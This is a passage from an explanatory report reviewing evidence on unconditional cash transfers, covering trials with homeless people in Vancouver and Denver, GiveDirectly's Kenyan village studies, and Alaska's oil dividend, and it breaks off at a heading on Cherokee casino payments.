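Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported much more encouraging results in 2022. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people, recruited through Twitter in seven countries, and asked them to spend it within three months. Recipients were happier than 100 people who received nothing, both while they spent the money and three months afterwards. The gains were about three times as large in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. A recipient with a household income of $10,000 gained about twice as much happiness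 as one with $100,000, and the researchers could detect a benefit up to an income of about $123,000.

If everyone received the same payment, the poorest would therefore gain the most happiness, but even fairly well-off people might notice a difference. Recipients knew the gift was part of an experiment, and gratitude may have influenced their answers. Six months is also too short to show whether the gains last.

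### People at high risk

Ryan Dwyer, Jiaying Zhao and co-authors gave 50 homeless people in the Vancouver area 7,500 Canadian dollars each and compared them with 65 who received no cash. In 2023 they reported that recipients spent 99 fewer days homeless over the following year and did not increase their spending on alcohol, drugs and tobacco. Recipients also used shelters less, which saved an estimated 8,277 dollars per person, slightly more than the payment.

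These results describe a selected minority. The researchers excluded people who had been homeless for a long time or had severe drug, alcohol or mental health problems, and only 31% of the 732 people screened qualified. They then lost contact with half of those who qualified, leaving 115. The housing results came from exploratory analyses. Recipients did not show the lasting improvements in wellbeing and thinking skills that the researchers had predicted.

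A larger trial in Denver enrolled about 800 homeless people. Some received $1,000 a month for a year, some received $6,500 at the start followed by $500 a month, and the rest received $50 a month. After ten months, more than 40% of the $1,000 group had a home of their own, up from about 10%, but so did more than 40% of the $50 group. People often join such trials at one of the worst points in their lives, and many recover without much cash. A good number of participants had also stopped answering the surveys by the ten-month mark.

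The Denver and Vancouver trials both excluded people with severe untreated addiction or mental illness, so neither can show what happens when someone with a severe addiction receives a large sum. Many people worry most about these recipients, and a payment to every adult would include them.

Britain has begun to produce its own evidence. In January 2026, King's College London announced a research centre with six randomised trials, one of which was due to report within months (*New 'Cash Lab' to test whether direct cash transfers can break cycle*, 2026). In March, *Cash Transfers for Care Leavers* (Sanders, Vallis and Ellingwood, 2026) reported results for young adults who had grown up in state care, a group at high risk of homelessness. Ninety-nine of them received £2,000. Six months later, the share in stable housing was about eight percentage points higher among recipients than in the comparison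 group, but this difference was only weakly significant and was smaller at twelve months.

After a year, recipients were also 6 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have been arrested, a difference of about five people among the 79 recipients who answered the final survey. Only 61% of the comparison group answered it, while 79% of recipients did, so the two groups' answers may not be comparable.

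Dropout was far more uneven in a Los Angeles trial of $1,000 a month, where response rates in the two groups differed by nearly 40 percentage points. Recipients reported worse health than the comparison group, but Miller and colleagues think the missing answers could explain the difference.

Results from other British trials are still scarce. *The Personal Grants Phase 1 project evaluation* (Piggott, Avila and colleagues, 2025) could not quantify the effect of a cash grant to homeless people. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Personal Grants project* started recruiting about 250 more participants in July 2025. A final report on personalised budgets for homeless people was due in autumn 2026, according to Big Issue, but does not seem to have appeared by early December.

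### The dispute over the American results

The Baby's First Years results started a public argument in the summer of 2025 because they were directly relevant to US policy. In 2021, Congress had temporarily replaced the Child Tax Credit with a monthly allowance of up to $3,600 a year per child, whether or not the parents worked. The trial paid about as much, at $333 a month. AEI's *It’s Not Surprising That No-Strings Attached Cash Didn’t Help Kids* (2025) presented the trial as a test of the reasoning behind that allowance. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had been sympathetic to cash payments, also concluded that they had helped Americans less than she had hoped.

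Defenders replied that the timing was unlucky. The Economic Security Project reported that some of the researchers thought pandemic aid and the rising cost of food, formula and nappies may have weakened the payments' effect. HeraldNet's *Cash grants do help children and families in poverty* criticized headlines such as AEI's *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn’t Helping the Kids* for omitting this caveat and the extra spending on children. The economist Oster wrote in *Does Giving Families Money Improve Child Outcomes?* that the results raised more questions than answers.

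School results and physical health did not improve in OpenResearch's trial either, though it paid $1,000 a month rather than $333. This weakens another reply, that $333 a month is too little to change a child's life in an expensive American city because it would not pay for full-time childcare or a move to a much better neighbourhood. Anyone who still thinks the payments were too small has to argue for considerably more than $1,000 a month, which no US trial has tested.

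Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that researchers judged the money by the wrong outcomes. Miller and colleagues themselves stress that recipients bought more food, better housing and more free time, and were better off, judging by their own choices, even if their cholesterol stayed the same. This is a good reason to give people money, but many supporters had instead promised better health and child development. A government that mainly wants those would probably do better to spend on health care directly.

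Some defenders also point out that the comparison groups improved a great deal. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) describes how employment and income rose in both groups of the OpenResearch trial, and in Denver people on $50 a month found housing too. Gains in both groups do not bias a randomised comparison, and they are a reason to distrust any programme that reports only its recipients' gains. But cash may add less when people are already recovering. If AI eliminated jobs faster than new ones appeared, far fewer people would recover without help, and none of these trials took place under such conditions.

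## Cash trials in low-income countries: whole villages and long horizons

Most trials in rich countries are too small and too short to show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. A dollar buys more in poor countries, so funders can afford bigger trials there. In Kenya, the US charity GiveDirectly has paid every adult in nearly 200 villages and promised 44 of them monthly payments for 12 years. Several trials also compare monthly payments with a lump sum.

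### Results from 72 programmes

In *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), Crosta, Karlan and colleagues pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. They included only randomised trials and left out programmes that combined cash with expensive extras such as training. Most of the results cover the first one to four years.

A simple average would treat every trial as a measurement of the same number, but cash may work better in some places than in others. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian model with two layers:

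estimate from one trial = true effect of that programme + sampling error

true effect of that programme = average effect + local difference

The model jointly estimates the average result and how much results typically differ between places. It moves imprecise results strongly towards the average and barely changes precise ones.

Ten of the 13 outcomes improved: household spending, spending on food, income, labour-market participation, school enrolment, food security, psychological wellbeing, total assets, financial assets and children's height for their age. Chance could explain the changes in the other three, which were hours worked, children's weight and the share of children who were stunted.

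At the typical total payment, labour-market participation rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 1.7 to 5.2. Part of this rise comes from two very high results in a single Nigerian programme, and there were only 17 estimates. Weekly hours rose by 0.3, with an interval that includes a small fall. The evidence against a large drop in work is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rise. The type of work changed more than the amount, as the share of people in wage jobs fell by about 12 points and the share working for themselves or their families rose by about 15.

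### Why cash can raise work or lower it

In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month reduced employment by about 4 percentage points. Extra income presumably makes people in Kenya want to work less too, but where they lack capital, being able to invest the money can outweigh that effect.

A farm labourer might find paid work three days a week and earn almost nothing on the other days. She would like to sell soap and cooking oil from home, but the stock costs $300 and nobody will lend her the money. A cash payment lets her buy the stock and earn more on her free days, so she works more even though she is richer. For a warehouse worker in Dallas, $1,000 a month does not raise the pay for an extra shift. He would also have more ways to borrow if he knew of a business with a very high return. The cash therefore affects how much he works mostly through the income effect.

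Returns on cash in poor countries seem to be very high. Crosta and colleagues found that each $100 paid as a lump sum raised monthly spending by about $2.50, which is consistent with a yearly return of around 30%. Cash can also pay for the bus fare to a job in town, or make a risky investment bearable because the family will still eat if it fails.

The researchers found that cash had very similar effects across the countries they studied. If scarce capital were the whole explanation, the effects should have been largest in the poorest countries. Even the richest countries in the comparison were middle-income, so the finding doesn't extend to the United States or Germany.

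### Money for poor households in western Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) used the programme to study both the recipients and everyone else in the area. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but the team ran its own surveys.

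The study covered 653 villages, about half of which received money. The villages were chosen at random, as was the share of villages paid in each local group, either a third or two thirds. The researchers could therefore compare people who had a lot of new money around them with similar people who had little. In each chosen village, GiveDirectly paid every household with a thatched roof, about one in three. The payments equalled about three quarters of what a recipient household spent in a year, and more than 15% of yearly output in the villages that got them.

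About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients and non-recipients were both spending 13% more than they otherwise would have. The non-recipients had not run down their savings, and most of their extra income came from wages. They did not work longer hours, so employers were probably paying more per hour.

The local multiplier measures how much an area's output grows for each dollar that arrives from outside. When a recipient buys a new roof, the money becomes income for the builder, who spends part of it at a nearby shop. The researchers estimated that Kenyan households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services produced locally. In a textbook model, the successive rounds add up to:

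0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

Over about two and a half years, the team measured a multiplier of 2.6 when they added up spending and 2.5 when they added up incomes. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures are less precise because few surveys took place in the first months after a payment, when spending was probably highest.

Prices hardly rose. The team recorded the prices of 70 products every month in 61 markets and found an average increase of 0.1%, and less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same villages, puts the average at 0.2%. This is probably because local businesses could sell more without hiring or expanding. The average business outside farming served only 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner who spends much of the day waiting can grind more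 maize at little extra cost.

Neighbours of Canadian lottery winners borrowed more and went bankrupt more often, whereas neighbours of Kenyan cash recipients gained. The Kenyan villages received much more money in total, and much of it reached the neighbours as pay. Egger and colleagues found that inequality in assets rose slightly within villages, which might bother people who care about their rank. But *Cash transfers*, a meta-analysis on the Happier Lives Institute's website that covers 37 studies, found no significant evidence of harm to the wellbeing of people who were left out. Recipients' wellbeing and mental health improved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations after about two years.

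### Twelve years, two years or all at once

GiveDirectly's basic income trial in Kenya comes closest to a test of a long-lasting dividend. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups:

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 2 years |
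| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments two months apart |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

About 23,000 adults received money. The researchers surveyed the villages between late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all three paid groups had received similar amounts. Differences between these groups should come from how the money was paid and what people expected next. The table compares each group with the unpaid villages, and † marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

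| | Long-term | Short-term | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14%† | +5% | +20%† |
| Business income after costs | +52%† | +27% | +65%† |
| Hours worked per household | +2% | +4% | +3% |
| Household income, not counting the payments | +20% | +27% | +51%† |
| Household spending | +5% | +8%† | +7% |
| Share of people with signs of depression, in percentage points | −8† | −7† | −4† |
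| Rating of own life, from 0 to 10 | +0.20† | +0.22† | +0.21† |

Total work did not fall in any group. Households in the long-term villages did about 100 fewer hours of wage work a year but added about as many hours in their own non-farm businesses, mostly small shops. Paying whole villages did not lead people to leave work together, though paying a whole town may have made this easier in Dauphin.

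The $500 lump sum helped businesses at least as much as the promise of 12 years of income, which will total about $3,300 per adult. In OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who was not involved in the research, called this an impressive finding from a "well-executed study". But the long-term recipients still had ten years of payments to come, so the comparison does not show which approach will help more in the end.

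Banerjee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of saving and borrowing. A couple in the monthly groups receives about $46 a month. If they save half, they need almost a year and a half to buy $400 of stock for a shop. In a short-term village, the payments stop six months after that, and so does much of their neighbours' spending. In a long-term village, the couple can keep restocking for another decade. A couple in the lump-sum group can open the shop in the first week.

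Savings clubs provide some support for this account. Members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot, so each gets a large sum in exchange for many small payments. Households in the long-term villages paid in about 70% more than those in unpaid villages, while the increases in the other two groups were much smaller. Poor Kenyans also seem to know that large sums are useful. When an earlier GiveDirectly programme offered households a choice, most preferred a lump sum to a series of payments of the same value.

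Depression fell about twice as much in the villages receiving long-term monthly payments as in the lump-sum villages, even though the lump-sum villages had larger economic gains. The researchers suggest that people who have put all their money into a shop worry about having no savings if it fails. People in the monthly groups had also received money within the past few weeks, which may have led them to report better mental health. Across the 72 programmes, gains in wellbeing also came mainly from payments that were still arriving.

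Comparing the short-term and long-term groups also provides a check on the three-year trials in rich countries. Both groups had received the same monthly amount up to the survey. The long-term villages seemed to invest more, though the difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues warn against using short pilots to predict the effects of a lasting policy. Such predictions may be wrong in different directions in different countries, since a 12-year promise may lead a Kenyan to open a shop, while a lifetime promise may lead an American to retire early.

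### How long the gains last

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) surveyed the same villages by phone for *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* and found that recipients had lost the extra income from the businesses they had started. Recipients were still somewhat less likely to be hungry, sick or depressed than people in villages that received no payments. The pandemic coincided with the lean season before harvest, so it may not have been the only cause of the lost income.

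The team does not appear to have published full results from any later survey. Payments began in 2018, so the long-term villages should receive money until 2030.

Walker and colleagues cite unpublished analyses in which recipients of the $1,000 payments were still spending 10% to 13% more three to seven years later. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (June 2026) gave a similar figure and said that ten-year results should appear within a year. In a Ugandan programme that paid groups of young people about $375 each, the gains had largely faded by the ninth year because others had caught up. They reappeared in the twelfth, during the pandemic, when men who had received cash were better able to keep their jobs and incomes. GiveDirectly interprets this as protection against a crisis, which is plausible, but the Kenyan businesses did not provide such protection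 in 2020.

### Infant deaths

The most striking benefit of the $1,000 payments was a fall in child deaths, which was discovered only years later. In 2023, Walker and colleagues asked families in the 653 villages about more than 100,000 births since 2011. In the comparison villages, about 40 of every 1,000 infants born to poor households while the payments were going out died before their first birthday. The payments reduced infant deaths among such households by 19.5 per 1,000, or 48%, and deaths before the age of five by 45%. Heath Henderson, an economist who was not part of the team, called the result "pretty stunning" in Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025).

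Families were recalling events from up to 12 years earlier, and some may have misremembered. But mortality was similar in paid and unpaid villages before the programme, and the difference that emerged during it disappeared once the payments stopped. Biased memories would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The effect on mortality was largest when money arrived around the month of birth, and there was essentially none when a family received it before the pregnancy began. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%, but mortality also fell in places far from a hospital, so better care at birth cannot be the only reason. Women's health also improved around pregnancy, and they rested more. From three months before a birth to three months after, women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of 53%.

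An evaluation that measured only jobs and earnings would have counted those hours against the programme, although they probably helped babies survive. Infant mortality fell most in the households with the smallest predicted gains in later spending. Some families may have had to choose between building a business and protecting a pregnancy.

Baby's First Years could not have found this effect because its payments started after birth. A regular dividend to every adult would reach women during pregnancy without anyone timing it.

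### Alcohol and tobacco

In 2017, David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed how cash transfers affect spending on alcohol and tobacco. Crosta and colleagues described the results as mostly no effect or even a decrease, and considered the question settled enough not to analyse it again.

Similarly, recipients in the large Kenyan trial spent about $6 a year more on alcohol, tobacco and gambling than they otherwise would have, after adjusting for Kenya's lower prices. This difference could easily be due to chance. Even the top of the confidence interval, about $23, is little more than 1% of the payment, adjusted the same way. Few households were surveyed soon after being paid, so this spending may have risen briefly without being recorded.

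People may also hide how much they drink, so in 2022 Banerjee and colleagues asked villagers in the basic income trial about their neighbours as well as themselves. Reports of their own drinking did not change, but villagers in the paid groups reported seeing fewer neighbours drinking every day and were less likely to call drinking a problem in their village. This evidence is valuable because alcoholism is a well-known problem in the area and the payments went to every adult, including heavy drinkers. However, a few of the heaviest drinkers could have got worse while the average improved.

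### What does not carry over to rich countries

The rise in self-employment is the result least likely to recur in a rich country. A Kenyan shop can start with a few hundred dollars of stock, while a shop competing with American supermarkets needs much more. Neither the OpenResearch payments nor Swedish and American lottery prizes clearly led people to work for themselves.

The health gains depend on how much people lack to begin with. In the basic income trial, 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the year before it began. Infant mortality among the poor Kenyan families was about 40 per 1,000, compared with roughly 5 or 6 in the United States. Even if cash halved the American rate, it would prevent about 3 deaths per 1,000 births instead of 20. The gains could be larger among American families with little money or medical care, but the national average would barely show them.

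The multiplier of 2.5 relied on spare capacity and on money from foreign donors. A government that funds payments by taxing another group reduces what that group can spend. The Kenyan programme was also too small to affect national interest rates, but a central bank might raise them in response to a large nationwide payment. Some local effect is still likely, since estimates of the local multiplier for government spending in the United States often range from 1.5 to 2. Cash may have a smaller effect because households can save part of it.

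The small rise in prices is the result most likely to mislead, because traders can bring in more soap and maize when demand grows, but the supply of land is fixed. In the basic income villages, owners valued their land about 15% to 20% higher than owners in unpaid villages did, a difference larger than all the money their households had received. These are owners' own estimates in a place where land is rarely sold, and they partly reflect better buildings. But people were also moving into some of the villages, probably because these had become more attractive places to live. A payment to everyone in a crowded city could similarly push up rents.

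## Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, and several AI proposals are modeled on it. Unlike GiveDirectly's payments in Kenya, the dividend has no end date.

### How the fund works

Oil production on Alaska's North Slope made the state suddenly rich in the 1970s. Legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, and in 1976 voters amended the constitution to save part of the oil money in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must put into the fund at least a quarter of the royalties that companies pay for extracting oil from state land. The fund's managers invest the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets.

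The constitution allows the legislature to spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted some of the earnings to go directly to residents. Supporters also hoped that a yearly payment would give Alaskans a personal interest in protecting the fund, according to Fortune (2025).

Most people who have lived in Alaska for at least a year qualify for the dividend, whatever their income, and children receive the same amount as adults. The legal formula gives residents about half of the fund's average yearly earnings over the previous five years, though the state stopped following it in 2016. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) explain in *Universal Cash and Crime* that oil revenue has made up only 2% to 3% of the money added to the fund each year since 1985. Under the formula, the dividend's size therefore depended mainly on financial markets outside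 Alaska. This helps researchers because large dividends did not usually coincide with local oil booms.

The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 per resident. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The extra $200 comes from high oil prices during the Iran war. Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

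### Building a comparison state

To estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, built a comparison state from a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control. Suppose 64% of Alaskans had a job before the dividend, compared with 60% of people in one state and 70% in another. Neither state matches Alaska, but a mix of the two does:

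0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% = 64%

If employment in Alaska and in the mix then moves apart after 1982, the gap is an estimate of the dividend's effect.

Jones and Marinescu used monthly government surveys from 1977 to 2015 to compare Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. They chose the weights so that the mix matched Alaska's employment, age, sex, education and industry as closely as possible before the dividend. The best match for employment combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In both Alaska and this mix, 63.9% of people aged 16 and over had a job before the dividend.

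After 1982, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the mix of other states, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +3.3 points. To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times with other states and starting years. About 94% of these produced a larger gap, although almost none of them involved a new dividend.

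Part-time work seems to have increased. The share of Alaskans in part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix (0.4 to 3.2), a rise of 17%, with the largest increase among married women. Since total employment did not clearly change, some people may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs. But the estimated increase in part-time work depends on which states Alaska is compared with. With a single mix of states for both outcomes, it shrinks to 1.1 points and could be due to chance, while employment rises by 3.2 points. When Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with Washington alone, the increase in part-time work almost disappeared.

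Two earlier changes could also have affected employment around the time of the first dividend. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, point out that Alaska completed a huge oil pipeline in 1977 and abolished its income tax in 1980. Jones and Marinescu found no sign that abolishing the tax changed employment, but they had only about two years of data to test this before the dividend began.

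### Whether spending created jobs

Lottery winners work less, so Jones and Marinescu expected the dividend to reduce employment somewhat. An average household received about $3,900 a year, which Jones and Marinescu valued at $119,000 over a lifetime. In Sweden, a prize of $140,000 reduced the share of winners with a job by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, the dividend should have reduced employment in Alaska by about 1.7 points.

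Their explanation for the missing fall is that Alaskans spent much of the money locally, and businesses hired more workers to serve them. They estimated the number of new jobs per resident as:

average dividend × share spent × share of spending that stays in Alaska × jobs per dollar

$1,495 × 0.5 × 0.69 × (1.9 ÷ $100,000) ≈ 0.010

This is one extra job for every 100 people, or 1 percentage point. It would offset more than half of the expected fall, leaving a net loss of about 0.7 points.

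The explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The confidence interval for employment extends down to −3.0 points, so it includes the 1.7-point fall expected if the dividend created no new jobs. The calculation also assumes that people spend half of the dividend. Jones and Marinescu got that figure by doubling an estimate of 25% to account for cars, furniture and other durable goods, which the estimate left out. Researchers measured the extra local income directly in Kenya but had to infer it in Alaska.

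Employment fell by 4.8 points in industries that compete with businesses elsewhere, but did not fall in those that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants. This offers some support for the idea that people wanted to work less but local spending created jobs. However, the comparison states matched Alaska's industries very poorly before the dividend, so the result is only suggestive. The study's firmest conclusion is that three decades of dividends did not cause a very large fall in employment.

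### Studies that find less work

Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn reported in 2018 that larger dividends led Alaskans to work less. They used yearly survey data and relied largely on differences in family size, since larger families receive more money. According to Bibler and colleagues, Feinberg and Kuehn's estimates imply that people work about 1% less when the dividend rises by 10%.

Taken literally, that response is implausibly large. If the dividend is $1,600, a 10% rise gives a family of four an extra $640, while 1% of two full-time wages could easily exceed that. Parents of several children may work less for reasons unrelated to the dividend. The method also leaves out any jobs the dividend creates across the state, because it compares Alaskans with one another.

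Bibler and colleagues studied how work changes after the dividend arrives, usually in October. They used monthly surveys of people aged 20 to 55 from 1994 to 2017, and compared years when the dividend was large with years when it was small. Before the payment, work followed a similar pattern in both. Afterwards, employed women worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week for each extra $1,000 per person, and the reduction lasted until February. Among employed women with a child aged five or younger, the reduction was 2.1 hours a week.

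Among men, by contrast, the share with a job rose by 1.7 percentage points for each extra $1,000 until the end of the year, probably because businesses hired more people to meet the extra demand. This is better evidence than Jones and Marinescu's that the dividend creates jobs, at least for a few months. When Bibler and colleagues ran the same analysis for the other states, which paid no dividend, none showed as large a fall in women's hours or as large a rise in men's employment.

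Women's shorter hours outweighed the extra jobs for men. On average, people worked 0.57 fewer hours a week for about five months, which reduced total work over the year by about 0.8%. That is roughly 12 hours per adult, or about $300 at a wage of $25 an hour. Adults therefore gave up at most about 30 cents of earnings per dollar received, and less if children's dividends count as part of their parents' income. This is similar to the 28 cents per dollar that households gave up in the OpenResearch trial.

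Comparing the months before and after the payment cannot reveal a permanent change in how much people work. Someone who works four days a week because they expect a dividend every year does so both before and after it arrives. Jones and Marinescu's method could in principle detect such a change, but its margin of error for employment is about 3 percentage points in either direction.

### What happens after payday

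Most Alaskans receive the dividend by direct deposit on the same day. Watson and colleagues used this timing to study police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, between 2000 and 2016. They reported that substance-abuse incidents rose by 14% on the day after the payment and by 10% over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime did not change.

Both effects make sense, since people with new cash can afford more alcohol or drugs, and some who steal when they are short of money no longer need to. Over a whole year, substance-abuse incidents rose by only about 1% and property crime fell by only 0.6%, according to ISER (2019), the Alaska research institute where the authors worked. The estimated net cost to society was at most 1.8% of the dividend. Police reports miss people who drink heavily at home without causing trouble, so the effect on drinking could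 be larger.

William Evans and Timothy Moore reported in 2011 that deaths among urban Alaskans rose by 13% shortly after the dividend was deposited directly into bank accounts. They found similar rises after other payments, such as military wages and tax rebates. They thought the most likely reason was that people become more active when they have money to spend, and activities such as driving carry risks. The Alaska estimate covers only 2000 to 2006. The state had roughly 60 deaths a week at the time, so a 13% rise among its urban residents amounts to a handful of deaths each year.

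Newer evidence is more reassuring. *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* (Steedle, Pickett and colleagues, 2026) examined hospital records of serious injuries and all reported deaths in Alaska from 2009 to 2019. According to the Juneau Independent, neither serious injuries nor deaths from unnatural causes rose in the month after the payment, even in urban areas. Evans and Moore counted deaths from all causes, including illness, so the two results do not directly conflict. But if people were dying because they went out and took more risks, accidents should have increased too.

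Richer households spend the dividend especially quickly. In *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, Küng (2020) used transaction records and found that recipients spent 25% of the payment on services and everyday goods within three months. High-income households with plenty of savings spent more than 50%. Among Canadian lottery winners, by contrast, those in poorer neighbourhoods spent a larger share of their winnings.

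The burst of spending in October is surprising because Alaskans know that the dividend is coming, and a family with savings could spread the spending over the year. But for a rich family the payment is small compared with its income, so it would gain little from careful planning. The burst is therefore not good evidence that people urgently needed the money.

### One payment or twelve

As in Kenya, a single payment helps people who find it hard to save. In October 2026, a family of four received $4,800, enough to fill a heating-oil tank for the winter, repay a debt or fly to see relatives. Monthly payments would be $400 each, and much of that might go on ordinary bills. But they would help more with a shortage in March or April, when many families have already spent the October money.

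Paying everyone at once also means that police and employers face the effects all at the same time. ISER suggests that spreading the payments out could reduce the harm. Substance-abuse incidents rise with the size of the payment, while property crime falls by about the same amount whether the dividend is large or small. Twelve smaller monthly payments might therefore reduce property crime every month while causing only small rises in substance-abuse incidents.

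This goes well beyond the evidence, because even the smallest dividend in the study was more than $800, several times a typical monthly instalment. A $100 payment may be too small to reduce theft. If substance abuse rises in proportion to the payment, twelve small payments would cause about as many incidents over the year as one large one, though the incidents would be spread out and so easier for police and hospitals to handle.

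### Children and poverty

*Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* matches payment records with reports to child protection services. An extra $1,000 in the first few months of a child's life made a report by age three 2.0 percentage points, or 10%, less likely. Child deaths also fell. These records do not depend on parents' survey answers, but a report shows only that somebody suspected abuse or neglect.

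The evidence on newborns is weaker, and any benefit to them is probably small. Wankyo Chung, Hyungserk Ha and Beomsoo Kim estimated in 2016 that an extra $1,000 increased birth weight by about 18 grams, or 0.5 per cent. Wyndham-Douds and Cowan, in *Estimating the Effect of a Universal Cash Transfer on Birth Outcomes*, later found no meaningful effect on newborns' health after allowing for changes in who had children.

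Watson and three co-authors estimated in 2019 that an extra $1,000 reduced obesity among three-year-olds by as much as 4.5 percentage points. That is a large effect for such a small sum, and it needs confirmation from other data before anyone relies on it.

The dividend clearly reduces poverty, because it raises the lowest incomes by the largest percentage. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that it lifted roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. They compared people's incomes with and without the payment. This comparison measures the immediate effect well but doesn't account for changes in how much people work. The long-term effect on inequality is harder to establish, because changes in the oil industry and in who moved to Alaska also affected incomes.

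### Dividends or public services

Alaskans value the payment. Jones and Marinescu cite a 2017 survey in which 40% said the dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, while 20% said they had made none. Most respondents (55%) thought the dividend had no effect on work, while 21% thought it encouraged work and 16% thought it discouraged it.

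The hope that residents would protect the fund has largely come true, but they have not managed to protect the dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the 2016 payment. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like other spending. Legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Residents have since received far less than the formula would give them:

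| Year | Under the legal formula | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,050 | $1,022 |
| 2024 | About $3,500 | $1,702, including energy relief |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 |

The formula is still in state law but is not in the constitution. The Juneau Empire reported that in April 2024 the state House rejected an amendment that would have guaranteed dividends under a formula.

Most of the fund's payout now goes to public services. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and in the latest financial year the fund sent the government $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division puts the cost of a $1,000 dividend at $674 million and a $1,500 dividend at $992 million. Each extra $100 therefore costs about $64 million, which implies roughly 640,000 recipients. If the state gave them the whole $3.8 billion,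 each would receive about $6,000 a year, but the state would need other money to pay for schools, police and roads.

Legislators faced this choice again in 2026. In April, the House voted 21 to 19 for a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in one-time school funding (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The final agreement kept some of the extra school funding but reduced the dividend to $1,000, plus the $200 for energy (KSTK, 2026). Cutting $500 from the dividend saved roughly $318 million, about twice what the House had planned to add for schools.

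Cutting the dividend affects household budgets in the same way as an equal tax on every resident. A $1,000 cut costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but only 1% of an income of $400,000. Keithley (2026), a columnist who favours larger dividends, makes a similar argument on behalf of middle- and lower-income families in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. An income tax could raise the same sum mostly from people with high incomes. State senator Bill Wielechowski said on social media that the problem was generous tax treatment of oil companies.

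The argument for larger dividends is incomplete because they leave less money for public services, which poorer families also rely on. A family with two children at a public school could lose more from a cut to the school's budget than it would gain from a larger cheque. Households that have no children or use few public services are more likely to prefer the cash.

Future Alaskans also have a stake in the outcome. The fund earned about $8.2 billion in the latest financial year, but for the second year in a row the state added none of it to the principal to offset inflation (Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026)). The money stays invested, but legislators can spend it later. At 3% inflation, a fixed dollar sum loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, so the constitutionally protected principal could shrink in real terms unless new royalties make up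 the difference.

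## Casino payments to members of Native American nations

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a self-governing Native American nation in western North Carolina, opened a casino in 1996 and began sharing the profits among all its members. Other families nearby received nothing, so researchers can compare neighbours, whereas they had to compare Alaska with other states. A team led from Duke University was already interviewing children from both groups every year about their mental health, so it knew how they had been doing before the payments began.

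### The payments and the children's trust

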